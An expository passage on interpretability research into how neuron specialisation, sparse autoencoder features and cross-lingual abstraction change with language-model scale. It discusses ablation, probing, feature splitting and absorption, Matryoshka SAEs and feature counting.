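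They then fixed such a neuron's output at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has 43 times as many neurons. This could mean that the larger model's neuron is more specialised, but it could also result from redundancy. If several neurons respond to French in general, the others can make up for a missing one. A reduction of about this size would occur if the larger model spread the same work evenly over its neurons.

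Average loss can't distinguish between these explanations. If the neuron had specialised in French nouns, for example, removing it should harm only predictions that depend on nouns. If it were redundant, removing it should do little harm to any prediction, and the harm should grow sharply only after removing several French neurons at once. Sparse probes are poor at finding such a group because they select the smallest set of neurons that can detect a feature, which leaves out duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons already found and probing again until no remaining neurons detect the feature well.

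The same difficulty arose with facts about people. Removing single neurons that detected a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, barely affected how well the model answered questions about these facts. Either other neurons carried the same information, or the model had worked out the fact in an earlier layer and these neurons were only responding to it.

### Reading examples by hand

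A researcher who inspects a neuron by hand doesn't need a list of features in advance. Elhage and colleagues inspected neurons this way in models of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, which lets large activations suppress small ones. For example, it turns activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). They hoped this suppression would make each neuron respond to a single feature. They also trained an ordinary model of each size for comparison.

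Three evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one to two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

| Model | Interpretable neurons, 1 to 40 layers | Interpretable neurons, 64 layers |
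|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation function | about 35% | 33% |
| Softmax linear units | about 60% | 42% |

In the ordinary models, the share of interpretable neurons hardly changed with size. With only 60 neurons per model, though, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate trend. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the new activation function helped less in the largest model. One possibility they suggest is that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator can't recognise in two minutes. If that is right, evaluators who inspect neurons quickly will underestimate how many have a clear meaning in large models.

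Neurons also responded to different things depending on their position in the network. In the larger models with softmax linear units, early layers had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a later layer fired on numbers only when they gave a count of people, whether written as digits or words. A one-layer model had a neuron for text in base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Comparing neurons from different depths could therefore make one model look more abstract than another even if size had no effect.

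### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A list of the 20 or so inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can leave out most of what it responds to, as one neuron in the smallest Pythia model shows. Gurnee and colleagues found this neuron, which responds to "prime factors", while looking for compound words. Across 300 million tokens, it also fired on many unrelated phrases. But when they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a reader who saw only that list would conclude that the neuron responded to little else.

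Elhage and colleagues later qualified their results, cautioning that a consistent set of top examples shows only that a neuron responds to one thing when it is very active. They had hoped that such examples would also be informative about weaker activations, but further experiments made them less optimistic.

What a neuron appears to respond to also depends on the texts used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, using four collections of sentences. On questions from the website Quora, one neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. On novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking out or handing over objects.

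Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections of sentences studied. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any given direction will therefore often have something in common.

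Random directions produced patterns 82% of the time, as often as neurons did. The "neurons" in this experiment were entries in the output of BERT's final layer, which have no nonlinear function of their own, and this weakens the result as evidence against neurons. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the MLP neurons of a Pythia model, single neurons predicted compound words better than random combinations did.

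When researchers compare models of different sizes, the main danger is mistaking a broad or mixed neuron for a specialised one. They can reduce that risk by looking at examples from the neuron's whole range of activations, taken from several kinds of text.

### Shared neurons or several specialists

When a probe does badly with one neuron but well with several, those neurons may have quite different roles. Several neurons can represent a compound word together, for example. In the 1-billion-parameter model, three neurons all fire on "social security", but each also fires on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase tested. This kind of encoding, called superposition, lets a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons. It causes little interference here because two different phrases can't end on the same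 token.

Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and other kinds of athlete. A probe for athletes in general would therefore need several neurons, as with "social security", but here the broad feature is a union of specialised ones. Recording which neurons fire together distinguishes the two cases, because all three "social security" neurons fire on the phrase, while usually only one of the sport neurons fires on a given athlete.

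The check fails for features that combine several properties. A model might recognise a living female footballer with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. All three would fire together, as in superposition, although each has a clear meaning. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to look at what else activates each neuron. If the neurons represent separate properties, the one for women should also fire on female politicians, whereas a neuron in superposition will also fire on things unrelated to the feature.

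That wider look also changed the interpretation of the athlete neurons. Most responded to any word connected with their sport, not just to players' names, but the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

A probe can score highly even when its label is wrong. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. The score was high because the examples without titles were random tokens, which rarely include a heading. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that probes provide no chance level for comparing the neurons behind two concepts.

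Some properties can't be detected from a small set of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, and their probe had to use about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They suspect that even this probe was detecting the model's reaction to an unexpected ending instead of falsehood itself. A probe also can't follow a feature that several layers build together.

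### Counting selective neurons in newer studies

At first sight, two newer studies disagree about whether neurons become more specialised. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, chose 1,000 neurons at random from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each activation *z* as

(*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²

where *z̄* is the neuron's average activation and *S*² its variance. This score averages about 1 over all inputs, so a much higher average on, say, French text means that French moves the neuron unusually far from its normal level. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues took the labelled category with the highest average score. These top scores were lower in larger models, and they concluded that neurons become less monosemantic, or less devoted to a single feature, as models grow.

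In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked separately at neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. To find them, they ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and paired two neurons if each was the other's closest match by correlation. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

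The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many shared ones, so they make up a smaller fraction of the total. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by checking whether each neuron's output favoured a few vocabulary tokens or affected them all about equally. In Pythia, the shared neurons became more selective as model size increased, while the other neurons stayed nearly unselective.

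This largely reconciles the two studies. The largest of these Pythia models has about 14 times as many neurons as the 160-million-parameter model. By Dravid and colleagues' rule, it should have roughly four to six times as many shared neurons, but their share of the total should fall by more than half. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would then contain fewer selective neurons, so the sample's average selectivity would fall even as the total number of selective neurons in the model rose.

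Wang and colleagues' categories are also few and broad, such as nine European languages or nine programming languages. A neuron that responds only to chemical names would fire in all nine European languages and look unselective. Some of the decline they measured could therefore come from neurons specialising in things outside these categories.

Dravid and colleagues explain their results by a limited budget, much as in the capacity accounts of superposition. The feature ranked *r* has an importance of *r*^−β, and *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network maximises

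Σᵣ *r*^−β ln(1 + *s*ᵣ)

while the sum of all *s*ᵣ stays within a limit proportional to the number of neurons *N*. The best solution isolates the features above a cut-off rank that grows as *N*^(1/β), and leaves the rest in superposition. If β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons isolates twice as many features, and 1 + *s*ᵣ quadruples for those it had already isolated. This produces both trends, but Dravid and colleagues assumed the budget and didn't derive it from training.

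For each shared neuron in Pythia, they also took the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them by type of document. In larger models, code and mathematics made up more of these passages relative to their share of the text, while general prose and conversation made up less. The other neurons showed no such shift, and all the Pythia models had trained on the same data, so differences in training data can't explain it.

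A shift towards code does not necessarily mean a shift towards narrower features, because a neuron for all program code would count the same as a neuron for one JavaScript command. The evidence also comes from top-20 lists, which have the weaknesses described above.

In a stricter test, Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98. A neuron outside the shared group that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more generally. A language model trained further on the functions the shared neuron chose did almost as well on new JavaScript as one trained on the correctly labelled functions.

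Methods that examine neurons one at a time will miss specialisation shared across a group. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) studied the neurons that language models use to process rare tokens. These neurons are scattered across an MLP layer but act together, and they were more specialised in larger models.

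## How the size of a sparse autoencoder sets the grain of its features

Comparing neurons in a small language model with neurons in a large one changes both the model and the units being inspected. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a researcher can change only the units by training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations from one frozen model. The model's own features stay the same, so if a larger SAE has a latent for geometry where a smaller one had only a latent for mathematics, the difference comes from the SAE.

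### What the autoencoder minimises

An SAE's encoder computes the latent activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector *x* from them:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec

Each latent therefore has two directions. Its row of *W*_enc determines when it fires, and when it does, it adds its column of *W*_dec to the reconstruction. These directions can differ, so a latent can contribute a property to the reconstruction without firing every time that property occurs.

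The loss adds a sparsity penalty to the squared reconstruction error. The simplest choice, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of *K* per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

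Bricken's group studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, or up to 256 per neuron, on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to do without a second network, by training language models whose own activations were very sparse. The neurons remained polysemantic, which they explain using a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, and that each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens,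 and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, so training can favour the mixed neuron, whereas an SAE minimises squared error, which doesn't necessarily favour mixtures.

### Finer latents and missing ones

In feature splitting, several latents in a larger dictionary divide a category that a smaller dictionary covered with one latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Bricken's group, in which a latent for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Feature splitting is the dictionary counterpart of the neuron splitting that researchers suspected in larger language models.

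Other latents capture information that a smaller dictionary missed, like those for certain chemical elements that Templeton and colleagues found only in a larger dictionary. Having more latents can therefore mean that the dictionary has recovered more of the model's information, or that it has divided the same information more finely.

To find out how much of each happens, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same text and the same sparsity penalty. Four of them show the trend:

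| Latents | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

After the first few doublings, the number of active latents per token hardly changes, so the larger dictionaries mostly describe a token with about the same number of latents from a much longer list. The first doubling reduced the error by 0.50, but the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, reduced it by only 0.07.

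Stitching copies latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent is classed as novel, because it carries something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, it is classed as a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same content and the stitched version now adds it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the latents were instead sorted by the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the nearest decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually lowered the error in GPT-2.

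When the second-smallest dictionary was compared with the smallest, 657 of its 1,536 latents, or 43%, fell below this line. The other 879 covered roughly what the smallest dictionary had covered with 768, so most of the added latents brought new information. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the same work for a lower share of novel latents, one third, which would still make about two-thirds of the *added* latents novel. The share also depends on where the line is. Leask's group chose it after looking at the data and set it at 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, so the shares for the two models aren't comparable.

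One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The latents closest to it in the smaller, 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one. The same pattern held on average across all 657 novel latents. The smaller dictionary's errors therefore come partly from missing features, not only from coarse ones.

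Leask and colleagues could turn one dictionary into the next larger one by adding the larger one's novel latents and then swapping groups of similar latents. Both steps reduced reconstruction error on average. Adding latents raised the number of active latents, while swapping lowered it, because the larger dictionary uses fewer active latents to represent the same content.

### Specialised latents that are really combinations

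The swaps also showed that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, so they can't have come from splitting a single broad one.

A larger dictionary could learn latents for combinations of features that the model represents separately. For a made-up model with three colour features and three shape features, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each feature, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. Its latents look more specialised, but the model has no separate feature for blue squares.

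Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.

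The researchers checked the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asking which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each component with its nearest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

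So a large dictionary's specialised latents are partly built from a small dictionary's broader ones. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein that no mixture of scientist, German and celebrity captures, or it may just reflect the meta-SAE's limits.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for a given task. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than Templeton's largest.

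### How a broad latent loses some of its cases

Splitting replaces a broad latent with specialised ones. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains but fails to fire on a few of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced this to the sparsity penalty, and a small calculation shows how the penalty causes it.

Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *t*, both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "sun" then produces the activation *s* (leaving out everything else about the sun), and "short" produces *s* + *t*. A dictionary with one latent for each direction rebuilds "short" with two activations of 1:

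*x̂* = 1·*s* + 1·*t*, with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

Now replace the second latent with one whose direction is halfway between the two. Its direction must have length 1, so it is (*s* + *t*)/√2:

*x̂* = √2·(*s* + *t*)/√2, with an L1 penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 0.59 lower. But the "starts with S" latent now has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain *s* twice. An encoder direction of *s* − *t* does this, because it gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

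The arrangement introduces no error because "short" always starts with S. If *t* sometimes occurred without *s*, the combined latent would be wrong in those cases. Absorption therefore needs a hierarchy in which the specialised feature never appears without the broad one.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent combined the directions of both. This absorption lowers the two features' average penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27. The SAE still recovered the two features that stayed independent.

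### The first-letter experiments

Identifying a word's first letter is a convenient test on real models because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and recorded its activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters and compared it with the best latent for that letter in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

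No dictionary matched the probes. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and low precision but high recall in dictionaries with many. The number of active latents thus changes how broad a latent looks, even when the model and the dictionary size stay the same.

In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although a probe for S classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired instead, as it did on variants such as "SHORT". The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words, so it added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 did on those words.

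Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the S direction was removed from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on its S component.

Chanin and colleagues also distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting. In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for the capital and one for the lower case, and a probe using both did much better than a probe using either alone. They count this as a split if an additional latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They count a word as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents activate, the full probe still identifies the letter correctly, and removing one other latent, whose direction overlaps with the probe's, does much more damage than removing any other.

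By this measure, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It also occurred in dictionaries the researchers trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses words that several latents absorb together and words on which the main latent fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later position, so removing latents at the word has little effect.

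The effect of size is awkward to study because a wider dictionary can make a model's broad features look patchy even when the model hasn't changed. High precision with low recall would normally suggest a narrow feature, such as a neuron for French nouns scored as a detector of French. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short" for a different reason, and no description based on the latent's strongest examples would reveal this gap.

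The gaps can also appear in far smaller dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a four-layer model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on Lily or Sue, which each had their own latent.

### Nested dictionaries

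A small dictionary keeps broad latents intact but misses rare features, and a large one finds more of the rare features but splits or absorbs the broad ones. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to provide both in one dictionary. Bussmann's group lined up the latents in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a longer run of them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the main part of the loss is

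Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

For Gemma 2 2B, the values of *m* were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

All five reconstructions use the first group, so its latents have to be useful for many inputs, much as a narrow encoder keeps the features that reduce the average error most. Only the full reconstruction uses the last group, so its latents can specialise.

The same rule discourages absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the last, turning off the S latent for "short" removes the S direction from the four smaller reconstructions. Each then gains a squared error of 1 in the example above, so using one fewer active latent now increases the total error. However, the rule does not discourage a specialised latent from absorbing a broad one in the same group, which may be why some absorption remains.

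Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a standard BatchTopK dictionary of the same size, trained on the same data in the same order. With an average of 40 active latents per token, they found:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a complete latent for female names alongside separate ones for Lily and Sue.

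The nested Matryoshka dictionaries isolated concepts better than all six alternatives in two tests. In the first, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender were correlated, then removed the gender latents and checked whether the classifier could still identify professions. In the second, they removed the latents for one class and measured whether classifiers for other classes also got worse. Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries scored about the same on an automatic measure of how well a short description predicts a latent's activity.

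As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 16,000 and 65,000, the Matryoshka ones improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the standard ones often got worse. This suggests that much of the splitting and absorption in large dictionaries comes from the training objective rather than from size itself.

Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer than training a standard dictionary, and reconstruction was slightly worse. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with standard dictionaries if many latents were active, but worse if few were. Researchers also choose the boundaries between the groups, so a latent's place among the first 2,048 shows that it helps with reconstruction at that size, but doesn't prove that the feature plays a more general role in the language model.

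### Features that can take up many latents

So far, this section has treated each feature as a single direction, which one latent can represent, but some features seem to need more than one. Engels and colleagues found that a cluster of GPT-2 latents represents the names of weekdays in a cycle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask how such multi-dimensional features, or feature manifolds, affect a dictionary as it grows.

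They treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ latents, the total loss is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), where Σᵢ *n*ᵢ = *N*

If a feature is simply on or off, the first latent brings the loss *L*ᵢ as low as it can go, and a second doesn't help. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the *N* most common features, so a larger dictionary adds features in order of frequency. The quanta model has the same ordering, with units of network capacity in place of latents. This ordering also matches the order in which Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries picked up concepts.

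In SAEs trained on points from a circle, each additional latent shortened the arc that every latent had to cover, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents lay around the circle. If the circle is a very common feature, adding another latent to it can reduce the overall loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent.

How bad this gets depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the *i*th feature fall as *i*^−(1+α), and let the loss on each feature fall as *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

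*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

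Nobody knows α or β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues suggest, as a very speculative guess, that α might match one of the published exponents for how language models' loss falls with size, 0.07 and 0.34. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Both guesses for α are larger than this β, so the number of features found would grow more slowly than the dictionary. Ten times as many latents would find 9.6 times as many features if α is 0.07, and about six times as many if it is 0.34.

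Their own experiments also suggest that SAEs may not waste latents this way. Real features vary in strength, so a feature that would otherwise form a hollow sphere forms a thick shell. SAEs trained on data of that shape used about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, and gained nothing from more. If a Gemma Scope dictionary were covering manifolds with thousands of latents, many of them would point almost the same way as a neighbour, but few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to a neighbour, and in the one dictionary the researchers examined, that neighbour had always stopped firing during training. A dictionary for the image classifier Inception-v1 had more near-identical pairs, though these could be duplicates. It is still unclear whether SAEs waste latents on manifolds in practice.

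### Counting features in models of different sizes

Training an SAE and counting the latents in use would be a convenient way to measure how many features a model has. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report such counts for four language models, ranging from 433 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 14,022 for one with 8 billion. They conclude that larger models contain more features for their method to separate.

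Unlike a standard SAE, ScopeSAE uses a single dictionary for activations from several layers. For each token, it multiplies each layer's activations by the gradient of the next-token prediction, normalises the resulting scores, and uses the layer with the highest score. A latent counts towards the total if its activation exceeds 15 and it is active in at least four contexts.

The training text, the number of training tokens (about 100 million) and the length of the passages were the same for all four models. Several other things were not:

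| Model | Latents | Active per token | Features counted | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The dictionary always had eight latents per dimension of the model, so larger models got larger dictionaries. That can't explain the whole rise in the number of features, since the dictionary grew less than fivefold while the number of features grew 32-fold. But most of the rise comes from one model. From the smallest Qwen to the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the number of features grew twelvefold while the parameter count only doubled, and this comparison crosses model families. Within the Llama family, eight times the parameters gave 2.6 times as many features from twice as many latents.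 The share of latents that counted as features rose only from 32% to 43%.

The threshold of 15 may account for part of the smallest model's low count. ScopeSAE rescales each activation vector so that its entries have a standard deviation of 1. The vector's squared length then equals its number of entries, which is 896 in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. Decoder directions have length 1, so a latent with an activation of 15 contributes a squared length of 225. That is a quarter of the total in the smallest model and about 5% in the largest. These shares are rough because latents overlap, but a latent has to account for much more of its input in the small model to reach the same threshold. Zeng and colleagues don't describe adjusting the threshold for model size.

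Changing the method on a fixed model can change the number of features found nearly as much as changing the model. On the 1-billion Llama, with 16,384 latents each, a standard TopK dictionary yielded 2,916 features and ScopeSAE yielded 5,319, almost twice as many. The count is quite stable for a single method. Tripling the training data raised ScopeSAE's count only to 5,579, and repeated runs differed by about 50.

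Counting latents also gives each one equal weight. Three latents for kinds of base64 text add three to the total, as would latents for a blue square, a red square and a green square. Neither obvious way of choosing dictionary sizes for the comparison solves this problem. Using the same size for both models leaves fewer latents per feature in the larger model, while using a larger dictionary for the larger model builds some of the expected increase into the measurement.

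A more informative comparison would train dictionaries of several sizes on each model and use stitching to measure how quickly novel latents become rare as the dictionary grows. It would also test for a fixed list of concepts, using probes on all the activations, as in the first-letter experiments. If the probe finds a concept in both models but the dictionary has a latent for it in only one, the difference comes from the dictionary.

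## Whether larger language models learn more abstract features

A feature is more abstract the more it responds to the same meaning in different surface forms, and counting features does not measure this. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who worked on feature visualisation and activation atlases, made an early prediction about abstraction and scale. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

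### From confused to crisp to alien

Olah predicted that as models get stronger, they become harder for people to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused concepts that only roughly match the real ones. Still stronger models can express the full concepts, so their abstractions become crisp. Around human-level performance, models become harder to understand again as they move on to abstractions that are just as crisp but alien to people. Hubinger suspected that this last decline in understanding comes from using human judges, and that it might not appear if the judges had AI assistance.

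Olah's example was that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. InceptionV1 has more layers and is more accurate, but it has only about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, which makes it an odd example for a claim about size. The conjecture is about how good a model is at its task, and it applies to size only to the extent that larger models are better.

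The confused stage resembles the behavior of toy networks with too few neurons, which mix unrelated features. But in the ordinary language models that Elhage and colleagues inspected, the share of interpretable neurons hardly changed with size.

### What would count as a test

Whether a concept is crisp is partly subjective, and nobody can label alien concepts in advance. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether larger models have more features that respond to a meaning however it is expressed. Translations work well for this test because a paragraph and its Chinese translation have the same meaning but share almost no tokens.

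A good test would count the features that fire on both a text and its translation, and compare that number with the overlap between unrelated texts. It would use the same training data and measuring tool across several model sizes, and intervene on the shared features to check that the model uses them. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

Even a clear result would settle only part of the conjecture, because a feature can be independent of wording without being crisp. For example, a polysemantic feature could fire on both salmon and court rulings in every language.

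### The same paragraph in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns sparse features to stand in for a model's MLP neurons.

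They first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to perform the language-independent part of the computation, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified diagram of the model's computation for every language.

To check that Haiku uses these features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the ones for antonyms and switched on features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. The intervention began to work at a similar threshold in all three languages, about four times the features' normal strength. Swapping "small" for "hot" worked in the same way. However, the shared features affected English output words more directly than words in other languages.

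One question may be unrepresentative, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics along with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. At each layer, they recorded the set of features that fired anywhere in each version. The overlap between two sets *A* and *B* is the intersection divided by the union:

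|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If each version activates 100 features and the two share 40, the union contains 160 features and the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers had the most overlap across languages. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, English and French. Some of the overlap between English and French could come from spelling, because they share an alphabet and many word fragments. Chinese doesn't share these with either language, so its overlap with them is better evidence of abstraction.

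Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does. The meaning of this figure depends on how overlap is measured. If two sets of equal size have an overlap score of *J*, each shares 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of its members with the other. Doubling the score from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore raises the shared proportion from 33% to 57%, which is less than double.

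The comparison covers only two models, so any other difference between them, such as the amount of Chinese in their training text, could also have produced the result. The transcoders used to find the features could also affect the result, because a transcoder that happened to learn a separate feature for each language would make its model look less abstract than it is.

### Longer texts overlap more

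The score also depends on the length of the text. In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported preliminary results in which the overlap between translations rose with length.

This could be an artefact. If features fired at random, each with a 1% chance per token, about 10% of them would fire at least once in 10 tokens, and two unrelated texts of that length would have an overlap of 0.05. After 100 tokens, 63% would have fired and the overlap would be 0.46.

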